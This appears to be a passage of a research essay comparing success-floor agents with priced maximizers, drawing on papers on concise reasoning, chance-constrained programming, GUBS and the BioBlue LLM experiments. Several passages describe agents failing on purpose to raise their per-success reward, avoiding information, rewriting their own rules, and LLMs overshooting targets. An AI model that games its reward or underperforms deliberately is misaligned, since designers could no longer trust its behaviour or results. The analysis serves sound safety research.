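| Effort penalty | Error at target 0.1 | Error at target 0.5 | Power at target 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed at 0.001 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 366 W |
| fixed at 0.0003 | +0.21 | +0.01 | 594 W |
| learned | 0.00 | +0.05 | 361 W |

The penalty that suited the slow target was too heavy for the fast one, and the one that suited the fast target made the robot overshoot the slow one. With the learned penalty, the robot did reasonably well at both targets but worse outside the training range. At a target of 0.6, it fell 0.04 short and used 774 watts.

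Since 2025, researchers have applied the same approach to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Longer reasoning takes more time and money, so they try to use fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) without losing accuracy. A simple method is to give the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtract a fixed amount per token.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports training a small model with a fixed price of 0.005 per token. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model's average answer shrank from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens and its accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 percent. The model was responding correctly to its reward, although the paper presents the result as a failure of the method. Saving 49 tokens raised the reward by 0.245, while losing 18.3 percentage points of accuracy lowered it by only 0.183. The fixed price was wrong for that model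 and those problems, much as a price of 20 is too low when route *a* costs 4.

In *Thinking Fast and Right*, Su and Cardie (2025) adjust the penalty per token during training. They first measured the model's accuracy on training problems, 0.62, and used that as the floor. The penalty rises when accuracy is above this floor and falls when accuracy is below it. Since the penalty applies to length, lowering it gives success more relative weight. Their method cut the number of tokens by more than half and lost less than 0.04 in accuracy. With a fixed penalty, training went well for about 100 steps, and then both accuracy and length collapsed.

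Adjusting the penalty raises the question of how fast to do it. When Su and Cardie adjusted it too slowly, it stayed high after the easy reductions had been made, and the model collapsed anyway. When they adjusted it ten times faster than their usual setting, an accuracy drop of 0.1 on one small batch of problems could cut the penalty from its starting value to zero in a single step. The penalty swung sharply but did less harm than under slow adjustment, because it returned to zero whenever accuracy suffered.

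*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same constrained problem but replaces the gradually changing Lagrange multiplier with a switch. Each training question has its own token budget. If the model answered the question correctly at least 80 percent of the time in the previous round, the budget shrinks by an amount that depends on how much the lengths of its correct answers vary. Otherwise the budget returns to its maximum of about 16,000 tokens. Across five mathematics and science benchmarks, the average response fell from 10,280 to 3,537 tokens and accuracy rose from 48.6 to 56.2 percent. The floor can't account for all of the gain in accuracy, because the method also trains the model to answer correctly.

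The switch also serves as a fallback rule. If a question is too hard for the model to get right 80 percent of the time, the model keeps its full budget and is trained only for correctness. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) applies a similar rule to groups of questions, penalizing length only once the model's accuracy on a group reaches a threshold.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether one setting could work across subjects. They compared their method, which uses an accuracy floor, with two others that aimed for a fixed length of 8,000 tokens. The fixed-length methods shortened a small model's answers in mathematics and logic but not in science, where its answers already averaged about 6,500 tokens. The method with the accuracy floor shortened answers in all three subjects for models of three sizes.

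Choosing the floor can be difficult too. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that a fixed accuracy threshold was hard to tune and didn't protect accuracy reliably during training. It instead requires the model to do about as well as a frozen reference copy, such as the model before its reasoning was shortened. This floor is relative to what the model could already do, not to the best that any policy could achieve.

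Other researchers put the constraint on computation instead. *LACONIC* (2026) maximizes reward subject to a limit on the average number of tokens. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) trains a system that decides, within a compute budget, when a model grading other models' answers should reason at length. The system's penalty on computation grew when the budget was tight and fell toward zero when the budget was loose enough not to matter.

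### Who sets the price?

These objections apply to a fixed price, but someone could defend the equivalence by recomputing the price for each environment. The constrained agent's plan is again among the maximizer's best plans, apart from the usual ties, if the price is 10 when *a* costs 1.5, 60 when it costs 4, and 100 when the routes cost 30 and 25.

This reply is correct, and it matters somewhat for safety. In the last row of the table, the constrained agent resembles a maximizer that values success five times as much as the one we started with. That should worry a designer who chose a moderate floor to get a moderate agent.

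But we needed the floor to calculate the new prices, along with the costs of both routes and their probabilities of success. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the right prices depend on how the environment responds to the agent's actions, which the agent usually doesn't know. Their algorithm therefore keeps the floor fixed and adjusts the prices, raising a price when the agent falls short of a requirement and lowering it when the agent exceeds the requirement. Combining a maximizer with such a rule is one way to build a success-constrained agent, and predicting how that agent will react to a new environment requires knowing the floor.

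In a true priced maximizer, the penalty for using resources doesn't depend on any floor. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a reward close to this. Users request a level of effort, and during training each level has its own penalty per token, which falls exponentially as the level rises. In the report's simplified analysis, this makes the preferred length of reasoning grow roughly in proportion to the requested effort. Nobody specifies an accuracy, so accuracy depends on what that much reasoning can achieve, and it will be lower on harder problems.

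The effect of a change also depends on when the method stops adjusting the weight given to the floor. Most of the training methods above adjust it only during training, and afterwards only the trained policy remains. If the environment then changes, nothing updates the weight or enforces the floor. The walking robot missed its target at 0.6 meters per second for this reason, and Gao and colleagues don't claim that their models will stay concise in unfamiliar domains. The algorithm of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keeps adjusting its weights while the agent runs, so it can recover from a change, but only after the agent has fallen short for a while.

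The final penalty also doesn't always explain the final behavior. In Su and Cardie's experiment, the penalty per token reached zero after about 100 steps and stayed close to it, yet the model's answers remained short. Training with no penalty from the start would not have pushed the model to shorten them. The earlier penalties produced the short answers, so someone who looked only at the final reward would not have predicted them.

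An agent that plans far enough ahead might also manipulate how much reward it gets for each success. Suppose this amount rises whenever the agent's success rate falls below the floor. The agent could then fail on purpose for a while to earn more for each later success. The language models above had little opportunity to do this, since each training step optimized the reward with that amount fixed at its current value. The designer would have to rule out this strategy in an agent that keeps learning and plans across many changes to the amount.

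## Does any one utility function describe the constrained agent?

A utility function that gives success a fixed weight can't describe the constrained agent in every environment, but a more elaborate function might.

No single utility function, fixed in advance, picks the constrained agent's plan in every environment, and three plans and a coin are enough for a counterexample. Some function will always fit a single choice in one environment, but that is a weaker claim, since one fits a thermostat too.

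### Three plans and a coin

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent ranks plans by expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) build on this theorem to work out which goals a reward can express.

The problematic axiom here is *independence*, under which an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds. Bowling and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers an apple to a banana. That person should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. The chance of chocolate is the same either way, so it shouldn't affect the choice. They add that the axiom once seemed unlikely and made people skeptical of the theorem.

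A success-constrained agent breaks this axiom. Suppose its floor is 0.9 and someone else tosses the coin:

| Plan | Probability of success | Expected cost | Meets the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 1 | yes |
| Y | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Z | 0.85 | 0 | no |
| Z on heads, X on tails | 0.875 | 0.5 | no |
| Z on heads, Y on tails | 0.925 | 1 | yes |

The agent picks X over Y because both meet the floor and X is cheaper. But it picks the gamble with Y over the gamble with X, because the gamble with X misses the floor. No utility function can produce both choices. If X has a higher average utility than Y, then the gamble with X also has a higher average utility than the gamble with Y, since both gambles include the same half chance of Z. For example, a priced maximizer prefers X to Y at any price below 10, and it prefers the gamble with X at exactly the same prices.

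The result holds even if the agent can randomize. It would then take each gamble half the time, which gives a success probability of 0.9 at a cost of 0.75. But a maximizer that strictly prefers X to Y would never take the gamble with Y.

The reversal happens because X uses up all the failure that the floor allows, while Y leaves some unused that can make up for Z. The value of extra success on tails therefore depends on what would have happened on heads. Expected utility cannot represent this dependence because it values each outcome separately and then adds the values.

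The two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows the same dependence. Moving from left to right does harm that runs starting on the right must offset, which limits how often the agent can move. When its chance of starting on the left rises from 0.51 to 0.75, the share of left starts on which it can move falls from about 96 percent to a third. If it always starts on the left, it can never move. Without the constraint, one policy would be best from every starting state, so the agent wouldn't need to know how likely each starting state was.

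The agent's preferences among the three plans also violate a second axiom, *continuity*. The agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so continuity requires some gamble between X and Z that it likes exactly as much as Y. No such gamble exists, because X is better than Y, but any chance of Z takes the gamble below the floor and makes it worse than Y.

A function of the whole plan can describe the agent. We can score a plan as minus its expected cost if it meets the floor and minus infinity if it doesn't. This score isn't an expected utility, because an expected utility averages the scores of individual runs, and the floor applies only to the plan as a whole. We could get a utility function by counting "came from a plan that met the floor" as part of each run's outcome, but that function includes the floor, so we still haven't described the agent without it.

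### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers argued about the same question in the 1970s and 1980s when studying *chance-constrained programming*, in which a planner optimizes an objective subject to requirements that must hold with at least a stated probability. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gave an example in which information made such a planner worse off. Sample information, such as the result of an imperfect test, had a negative expected value, and perfect information had an even lower one.

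In ordinary decision theory, free information never has a negative expected value. As Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020) explain in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, an agent that learns something can still do what it would have done in ignorance, so its best plan with the information is at least as good as its best plan without it. By the same reasoning, perfect information is worth at least as much as any test.

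A small example produces Blau's ordering. Suppose the world is in a good state with probability 0.9 and a bad state otherwise. A fragile plan uses 1 unit of resources and works only in the good state, while a robust plan uses 10 units and always works. Giving up uses none. The floor on the probability of success is 0.9. Before acting, the agent may learn the state, or it may see the result of a test that detects the bad state half the time and never gives a false alarm. For now, the agent can't randomize.

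| What the agent learns | Expected cost, floor re-imposed after the news | Expected cost, floor set at the start |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 |
| the test result | 1.45 | 0.95 |
| the state | 1.9 | 0.9 |

An agent that learns nothing takes the cheap plan, which costs 1 and just meets the floor. If it learns the state and must then meet the floor again, it has to pay 10 in the bad state, where the cheap plan has no chance of working, and 1 otherwise. The bad state occurs a tenth of the time, so the average cost is 1.9. Perfect information is therefore worth −0.9 and the test −0.45. Blau also found that perfect information was worth less than the test.

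If the floor applies once, at the start, the order is normal. The agent intends to use the cheap plan after good news and give up after bad news. It still succeeds with probability 0.9 and saves the cost of attempts that were bound to fail.

The agent with the re-imposed floor now succeeds every time, but only because it can't randomize. An agent that can would give up a tenth of the time after either kind of news, for an expected cost of 1.71. It would succeed with probability 0.9, the same as without the news, but its expected cost would be 0.71 higher.

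Information that barely changes the agent's confidence can also greatly raise its expected cost. Suppose a test moves the agent's confidence in the good state from 0.9 to either 0.901 or 0.899, with equal probability. Without randomization, the agent must switch to the robust plan half the time, and its expected cost rises from 1 to 5.5. With randomization, the expected cost rises only to about 1.04, because the agent can make up the small shortfall by choosing the robust plan with a small probability.

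Pozzi and colleagues worry about this in the regulation of buildings and infrastructure. If a manager must repair a structure whenever its probability of failure is too high, the manager may pay to avoid an inspection. They also cite an environmental cleanup where the people in charge took few field samples to reduce the risk of contradicting a computer model that predicted success.

Pozzi and colleagues point out that a rule forbidding an action in a certain state fits into a table of losses, because we can give the forbidden combination an infinite loss. A rule forbidding an action given a certain *belief* doesn't fit into any such table. One could treat the rule as part of the outside world, like police who close a building once its estimated risk passes a limit. The agent then has no constraint of its own, but information now affects what the police do as well as what the agent knows,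 so the usual guarantee that free information can't hurt the agent no longer applies. As a remedy, Pozzi and colleagues discuss penalties and incentives, which in effect replace the strict limit with a trade-off.

### Were the two problems equivalent?

In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Charnes and Cooper (1975) complained that Blau had moved from his example to philosophical objections that he only sketched. In *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, Jagannathan (1985) extended a Bayesian treatment of sample information to chance-constrained problems. His version used a utility function, and information did not have negative value in it.

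LaValle objected in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) that maximizing Jagannathan's utility function isn't equivalent to solving the original constrained problem, and that Blau's example therefore stands. Jagannathan replied in *Response* (1987) that LaValle had wrongly required the utility function to be linear in one of its arguments, and offered a counterexample. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987), Nau then used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

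*On the “Bayesability” of chance-constrained programming problems* (1986) had given the general result a year earlier, for problems with finitely many options and an expected value to optimize. If the plan that would be best without a floor can miss the goal, no single utility function can reproduce the solutions at every floor. This applies to the agents discussed here, because without a floor their best plan would be to give up and avoid all cost.

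So LaValle was right about equivalence, at least if equivalent problems must lead to the same choices. The coin example shows this without relying on the disputed point about linearity. Blau's dilemma is weaker evidence against floors in general, because information in the good-state example has negative value only when the floor applies again after the news, and a planner can avoid that.

A parallel dispute concerned whether chance constraints are useful in practice. In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) compared them with a method in which the planner pays to correct shortfalls after they occur. They distinguished mathematical from economic equivalence and argued that going from one method to the other loses much practical usefulness. They called chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".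 Charnes and Cooper (1983) replied in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* that the critics had made an error in their simple example. In *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984) considered that issue tangential and kept their conclusions.

### How close can a utility function come?

A utility function can guarantee part of what a relative floor guarantees. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) proposes one called "Goals with Utility-Based Semantics". Each run earns a utility u(C), which falls as its cost C rises, plus a fixed bonus K if it reaches the goal. A priced maximizer also gets a fixed reward for success, but its costs can grow without limit, whereas u(C) stays within a fixed range. If that range is 0 to 1, lowering the cost can add at most 1 to the utility. An agent with K above 1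 therefore prefers any successful run to any failed one, whatever their costs.

The fixed range also limits how much probability of success the agent will trade away. Suppose one plan succeeds with probability P and another with a lower probability P′.

- The first plan is worth at least K·P, because costs can't push its utility below that.
- The second is worth at most (K + 1)·P′. Freire and Delgado treat a failed run as infinitely costly, so it earns nothing, and a successful run earns at most K + 1.

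The agent can prefer the second plan only if (K + 1)·P′ > K·P, or equivalently P′/P > K/(K + 1). A bonus K of at least α/(1 − α) therefore keeps this ratio above α. For α = 0.95, a bonus of 19 is enough. The usual exponential version sets u(C) = e^(−rC), where r controls how quickly u falls as the cost C rises. Since u stays between 0 and 1, a bonus of 19 works in every environment.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024) illustrates the guarantee with a trip to the airport. A traveller arrives on time with probability 0.999 by leaving now, 0.998 by leaving in two hours, and 0 by staying at home. Guaranteeing α = 0.998 requires a bonus of 499. The agent then can't stay at home, but it may leave at either time. According to the paper, only GUBS and α-MCMP, the relative-floor criterion from the two-route example, can give this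 guarantee for every α. Other criteria that trade success against cost can't guarantee any α above zero.

GUBS can satisfy the guarantee and still choose differently from the constrained agent. In the two-route example, an agent with a relative floor of 0.95 always takes route *b*, at a cost of 1. With r = 0.1 and a bonus of 19, GUBS scores route *a* at 19.82 and route *b* at 18.91, so it takes route *a*, at a cost of 2, for a higher success rate than the floor requires. GUBS would take *b* only if we lowered the bonus below about 0.82, which would reduce the guaranteed ratio to 0.45.

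GUBS does resemble the constrained agent in accepting high costs to reach the goal. If the routes cost 3,000 and 2,500, a maximizer with a price of 20 gives up, but GUBS with a bonus of 19 still takes *a*, which scores about 19 compared with 0 for giving up. Because u(C) flattens out at high costs, a GUBS agent that has already incurred a high cost loses little by adding to it. Its best next step can therefore depend on its cost so far, which isn't true of a priced maximizer.

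### Can someone exploit the agent?

Defenders of expected utility argue that if an agent violates the independence axiom, either someone will exploit the agent, or the agent will notice its losses and turn itself into a maximizer.

A trader could use the three plans to exploit the agent. Suppose the agent must meet its floor of 0.9 afresh at each moment, and it holds the gamble that gives Z on heads and X on tails. The trader offers to replace X with Y for a small fee, and the agent accepts because its current gamble misses the floor. The coin then lands on tails, so the agent has Y at a cost of 2. X would now meet the floor at a cost of 1, so the agent pays the trader another small fee to swap back. It ends up with X, as it would have without trading, but has paid two fees.

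Someone who knew the state of the world could also charge the agent for not revealing it. In the good-state example, an agent that can't randomize would pay up to 0.9 on every job to avoid learning the state. Pozzi and colleagues regard such behavior as rational for someone under an outside rule, but the designer presumably didn't intend the agent to make these payments.

An agent that foresaw these losses would want to change its own rule. If it expects to meet the floor again after learning the state, its expected cost is 1.9. If it can commit in advance to giving up after bad news, its expected cost is 0.9, and it still meets the floor as judged before it learns the state. So the objection is right that a re-imposed floor is unstable in an agent that can rewrite its rules.

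The agent can avoid the losses without becoming a maximizer if it chooses one plan at the start and keeps to it. It then refuses the trader's second offer, because taking X on tails would bring the whole plan down to 0.875. It also welcomes free information. After tails, it still spends 2 on Y to make up for Z, which can no longer happen. The trader can't profit from this, though some people would call it irrational.

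The objection is stronger when an agent does many jobs, each with its own floor. Suppose a robot alternates between the original two routes and an easier pair on which *a* costs 1.5 instead of 2. With a floor of 0.98 on each trip, its average cost is 1.6 on hard days and 1.3 on easy days, or 1.45 overall. The extra cost per unit of success is 20 on hard days and 10 on easy days. With a single floor of 0.98 on its average success, the robot would always take *a* on easy days and accept a success probability of 0.96 on hard days. Its average cost would fall to 1.35 with the same average success. A priced maximizer with a price of 20 could choose the same plan, though it would be indifferent between routes on hard days. The more jobs a single floor covers, the more consistently the agent trades success against cost, which makes it more like a maximizer with one price.

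An agent that commits to a plan must also remember it. Many planning programs recalculate the best plan from the current situation at every step. Such a program may re-impose the original floor each time even if nobody intended it to, which can also lead to repeated attempts after failures. To prevent this, the program has to store a separate target for each branch of the plan. In the coin example, the target after tails is 0.95, because Z on heads reaches only 0.85 and the two must average 0.9. In the good-state example, the target is 1 after good news and 0 after bad.

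## Does the agent stop once the floor is met?

Suppose an agent can attempt a job as often as it likes. Each attempt costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.9, and the agent sees at once whether it worked.

| Plan | Probability of success | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never try | 0 | 0 |
| Try once | 0.9 | 1 |
| Try up to twice | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| Retry until it works | 1 | 1.11 |

If a floor of 0.9 is set at the start, the constrained agent can try once and stop, even if the attempt fails. Another attempt would probably work, but the plan as a whole already had a 0.9 chance of success, so the agent has no reason to spend resources on it.

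For a priced maximizer, an attempt is worth 0.9λ and costs 1, so trying is worthwhile whenever λ is above 1/0.9, or about 1.11. This threshold is the same after nine failures as at the start, so the maximizer retries until it succeeds if λ is higher and never tries if λ is lower. At the threshold, which is the shadow price, every plan in the table scores zero and the maximizer is indifferent.

On most jobs the two agents hardly differ. The persistent maximizer makes 1.11 attempts on average and needs more than three only once in a thousand jobs. But if persistence causes harm, it's probably in those rare long runs, which the constrained agent never has.

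The constrained agent loses this advantage if the floor is re-imposed after each failure. Stopping would then leave it with no chance of success, so it has to try again after every failure. It ends up succeeding with probability 1 at a cost of 1.11, exactly like a maximizer with a high price. (An agent that can randomize, and knows that it will face the floor again, could give up with probability 1/11 before each attempt and still have a 0.9 chance of eventually succeeding.) A planning program that re-imposes its floor by accident, as described earlier, would be just as persistent.

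### Jobs that may be impossible

A re-imposed floor can make an agent more persistent than a price would. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the job is impossible, perhaps because the delivery address doesn't exist. Otherwise each attempt works with probability 0.9, as before. Each failure is evidence that the job is impossible, so the chance that it is possible falls from 0.95 to about 0.66 after one failure, 0.16 after two and 0.02 after three.

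A maximizer with a price of 20 makes three attempts and stops, because a fourth would be worth only about 0.34 but cost 1. A constrained agent with a floor of 0.9 set at the start stops sooner. It tries once and, if that attempt fails, tries a second time with probability 0.53. It then accepts the result.

If the floor is re-imposed, the agent can no longer meet it after the first failure, because its best chance is then 0.66, so its fallback rule takes over. If that rule is to maximize the probability of success, the agent keeps looking for a nonexistent address for as long as it runs. A re-imposed relative floor of 0.9 has the same effect. One more attempt always secures 0.9 of whatever chance remains and stopping secures none, so the agent must always try again. In this example, whether the agent stops depends more on when the floor is applied than on how high it is.

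### Failing on purpose

The seemingly reasonable rule of accepting failure after one honest attempt can lead an agent to fail when it could easily have succeeded.

The α-MCMP criterion, which supplied the two-route example, comes with a short proof that an agent that can give up never needs to exceed its floor. Take any plan with expected cost C and a probability of success P above the floor p. Now suppose the agent randomizes before it starts, following the plan with probability p/P and otherwise giving up at no cost. It then succeeds with probability (p/P) × P, which is exactly p. Its expected cost is (p/P) × C, which is lower than C unless C is zero. The criterion can therefore require the probability of success to equal the floor without raising the lowest expected cost the agent can achieve.

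Suppose route *a* always succeeds and costs 101, route *b* succeeds with probability 0.95 and costs 100, and the floor is 0.95. Always taking *b* meets the floor at a cost of 100. The agent can do better by taking *a* for 95 percent of deliveries and staying at home for the rest, which meets the floor at an expected cost of 95.95. It then does not attempt one delivery in twenty, even though *a* would always succeed.

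In the repeated-attempts example, the agent could likewise abandon a tenth of its jobs at the start and keep trying the rest until they succeed. This gives a success probability of 0.9 at a cost of 1, the same as making one attempt at every job. The definition of a success-constrained agent doesn't favor either plan, though a customer or anyone worried about persistence might.

In experiments on three standard planning problems, plans chosen by α-MCMP always succeeded with exactly the required probability, however low it was. Those chosen by GUBS, the utility function with a bonus for reaching the goal, usually succeeded more often than required. In a river-crossing problem where both methods had to secure only a hundred-thousandth of the best achievable probability of success, GUBS with one of its settings still succeeded about 7 percent of the time.

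The proof depends on giving up being free. If cancelling a trip costs 1.5 and the routes cost 2 and 1, an agent with a floor of 0.9 always takes *b* and succeeds with probability 0.95. It exceeds its floor because failing more often would cost more. (Which failures look cheap depends on how the designer measures cost.)

Whether the agent stops also depends on it having a cost to minimize. In a simulation by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, a floor-only agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions and had nothing else to optimize. Over 100 runs, its average time in each region was well above the requirement. The requirements took up only half of its time, and it had no reason to spend the rest outside those regions.

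A constrained agent stops at the floor because of the cost, not simply because extra success is worth nothing to it. It won't incur any cost for extra success, but it will accept extra success that adds no cost, and it will actively avoid extra success if doing so lowers the cost. A designer who relies on the floor to limit the agent's efforts and leaves out the cost has therefore removed what limits them.

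### Doubt about whether the job is done

So far we have assumed that the agent knows whether it has succeeded. Real agents are often unsure, and a common worry is that a maximizer would keep checking forever because a little doubt always remains.

Suppose a robot has dropped off a parcel and is 90 percent sure that it chose the right door. It can go back, check, and correct any mistake. Each round removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, so the robot's confidence rises to 0.99, then 0.999, and so on. If the robot can't randomize, it makes this many rounds:

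| Agent | A round costs 1 | A round costs 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Floor of 0.999999 | 5 | 5 |
| Floor of 1 | never stops | never stops |
| Price of 20 | 1 | 7 |
| Price of 1,000,000 | 5 | 11 |

The worry is overstated for a maximizer with a moderate price. When a round costs 1, a maximizer with a price of 20 stops checking after the same number of rounds as an agent with a floor of 0.98. If the cost per round falls, the maximizer finds more rounds worthwhile, but the number needed to meet the floor stays the same because it depends only on how fast the doubt shrinks. This is an advantage of a floor for an agent that has, or may later get, far more resources than it needs.

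Most of this advantage disappears when the floor is close to 1. If each round of checking lowers utility by 1, an agent with a floor of 0.999999 checks as often as a maximizer that assigns success a utility of one million. An agent with a floor of exactly 1 never stops checking, because no number of rounds brings its doubt to zero.

Some doubt can't be removed. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance that the robot's address list is wrong, and going back to the door can't reveal this. The robot's probability of success can never exceed 0.97, so a floor of 0.98 is unreachable. A robot whose fallback rule is to maximize success would keep checking forever, even though its floor looks modest. With a relative floor of 0.98, the robot would meet the floor after one round. A designer who prefers a plain floor has to set it below what the agent's evidence can establish, which may be hard to know in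 advance.

It also matters here when the floor applies. If it applies to the robot's current confidence, a robot that checks the door and finds a mistake has to fix it. The robot may then prefer not to check, for the same reason that information had a negative value for Blau's planner. If the floor is set at the start, the robot's plan already covers what to do after finding a mistake, which may be to leave the parcel at the wrong door.

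### Goals that must last

An agent that must maintain a condition never finishes, so the floor needs a time frame. Suppose a robot looks after a gate that has a 0.01 probability of blowing open on any day the robot doesn't guard it. Each morning, the robot can close the gate without penalty if it is open.

If the floor of 0.98 applies to each day separately, the robot needn't guard the gate, since an unguarded gate stays shut with probability 0.99. But suppose the same floor applies to the gate staying shut for a whole year. Without guarding, the chance of this is under 3 percent. If guarding cuts the daily risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the chance is still only 69 percent. To meet the floor, the robot would have to reduce the daily risk to about 1 in 18,000.

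With no end date, no constant daily risk is low enough to meet the floor, because the gate will eventually open. The risks of all future days must add up to no more than about 0.02, so the robot must keep making the gate safer for as long as it exists. Lowering the floor barely helps, because even at a floor of 0.5 the daily risks can add up to only about 0.7.

Here a modest floor leads to unlimited effort, although each day's target looks easy. A designer can avoid this by setting the floor on the share of days when the gate stays shut. The robot then meets a floor of 0.98 by closing the gate every morning, and it can still meet the floor after a bad day.

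### Prices that remember past shortfalls

The monitoring problem from earlier also has floors on shares of time, a third for each of two regions. The algorithm of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues updates each region's price after every period of ten steps:

new price = old price + 0.5 × (1/3 − share of the period spent in the region)

The 0.5 is the step size, and a multiplier that would fall below zero is set to zero. If a multiplier starts at zero and never returns to it, it equals half the total shortfall so far, measured in periods. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore interpret the multiplier as a memory of how far the agent has fallen behind.

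The agent doesn't settle at its floor under this rule. In the paper's experiment, the price in region 1 repeatedly fell below 1 and rose above it again. The agent left the region at the first opportunity when the price was below 1, and stayed for a whole period when it was above. Its share of time in region 1 averaged exactly a third over the whole run. The paper proves that, under some assumptions, such an agent meets all its requirements in the long run with probability 1. It also comes close to the best possible result on its main objective, and closer with a smaller step size.

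The same rule applies to the repeated-attempts job, with a floor of 0.9 on the average success rate over many jobs. The agent skips the job when the price is below 1.11 and retries until it succeeds when the price is above 1.11. A skipped job raises the price nine times as much as a success lowers it, so the agent tends to skip one job and then complete the next nine. This gives it the right success rate at the right average cost, but on any single job it either does nothing or persists without limit.

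The memory causes trouble when something stops the agent from working. If the agent in the monitoring problem is blocked completely, it spends no time in either region, so each price rises by 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17, every period. Nothing in the rule stops the increase, so after 30 periods each price is 5 higher.

Suppose the agent is then released with both prices at 6. Each region is now worth far more to the agent than the base, so it spends time at the base only when moving between regions. Even ignoring that travel, it needs 60 periods to make up for what it missed in 30. A re-imposed floor would create no such backlog, because that floor depends only on what the agent can still achieve.

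The proof doesn't cover a permanent block, because it relies on Slater's condition, which a blocked agent can't satisfy. A long block can also push the prices outside the range the agent was trained on, where its behavior is hard to predict. A designer could cap the prices, as with the shadow price earlier, or freeze them whenever the agent can't act. Freezing seems better if people are doing the blocking, since the agent would resume with the same prices it had before.

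Slow learning also makes the weight on a requirement overshoot. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues compared their agent, which had already learned what to do at each weight, with one that had to relearn its policy as the weights changed. For the second agent, the weight on region 1 passed 1 about 8,000 periods before the behavior changed. The weight kept rising in the meantime, and the agent had larger temporary shortfalls, although it too met the requirements on average.

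### Do language models stay at a target?

The agents above follow a floor because their planning or learning rule contains one. A language model can also be given a target in words, but it is an open question whether the model will treat that target as a limit.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this with two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did several control tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per task. In the simplest task, the model had to keep one quantity near a target by choosing how much to consume at each step, while random events pushed the quantity up or down. Another task had two such quantities, each with its own target. In a third, which had no upper limits, the model divided up to ten units per step between two stores, and each unit earned less the more its store already held. In the fourth, the model had to harvest potatoes without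 using up the stock.

The prompts included the rules and an instruction to aim for the best rewards. After each step, the model received the new state and its rewards, which fell when a quantity moved too far from its target in either direction. The rewards therefore gave the model no incentive to go past a target.

Both models mostly succeeded with one target. With two, they often handled both quantities well for a while and then drove one of them far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then kept consuming for the second one and finished 227 above the target. In another run, it raised its consumption by 5 at almost every step until it was consuming more than 300 units at a time, and it finished 10,978 above the target. In the task with two stores, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the same store from step 11 to the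 end of one run, and ended with 1,076 units in one store and 154 in the other.

These are selected examples, and the paper gives no failure rates. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, a post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the pattern because the failures began at different steps and affected different quantities. That is a good reason to publish individual runs, but a count of failed runs would also have been useful. They report that some runs succeeded to the end, and that a model that went wrong usually didn't recover. Telling the models that balancing the two stores is beneficial helped considerably, though some runs still failed.

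Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the failures resemble those of a runaway optimizer. They suggest, among other possibilities, that the models fall back on maximizing without limit when they are uncertain. But if the models were maximizing anything, it wasn't the reward they were given. Consuming 300 units when a quantity is already thousands above its target lowers that reward, so a competent maximizer of it would have stopped.

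A revised abstract of *BioBlue* also offers a simpler hypothesis, that the models copied their own recent actions. Every earlier action was in the prompt, and a model that has just consumed 15, 20 and 25 units may continue the series with 30. The abstract leaves open why the failures occur only with more than one objective, since the models could also see their earlier actions in the single-target task and coped. The models didn't need this history to do the tasks, so rerunning the tasks without it would test the hypothesis directly.

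Pihlakas and colleagues also cite slot-machine experiments by Lee and colleagues, in which language models went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their own target amounts and bet sizes. This doesn't show that targets fail to restrain models, because the models gained both freedoms and larger bets alone could explain many of the bankruptcies. A target that a model sets for itself is also a weaker limit than one set by somebody else.

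These results are weak evidence about an agent with a real floor. The targets in *BioBlue* were ranges for a quantity, not probabilities of success, and consumption carried no penalty apart from its effect on the rewards. The models didn't calculate the plan with the lowest penalty, so their behavior can't be evidence that such a plan exceeds its floor. Both models also date from 2024, and much more capable ones have replaced them. The experiments do show that an agent given a limit in its prompt doesn't reliably keep to it, even after doing so for 40 steps.

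A closer test would give a model repeated jobs, a required success rate and a charge for every attempt. The experimenters could count the attempts the model makes after its plan has met the requirement, and see whether that number changes when they lower the charge.

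## What does minimizing cost make the agent do?

A success-constrained agent has no reason to seek more success once it reaches the floor, but it has no similar limit on reducing cost. Suppose two plans both succeed with probability 0.98, and one uses 1.60 units of battery while the other uses 1.59. If the designer counted only battery use as a cost, the agent takes the second plan, even if it saves battery by driving over a flower bed.

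Among plans that are equally likely to succeed, the success-constrained agent and a priced maximizer with the same cost measure both choose the one with the lowest cost. A floor therefore does not protect against harms that the cost measure leaves out.

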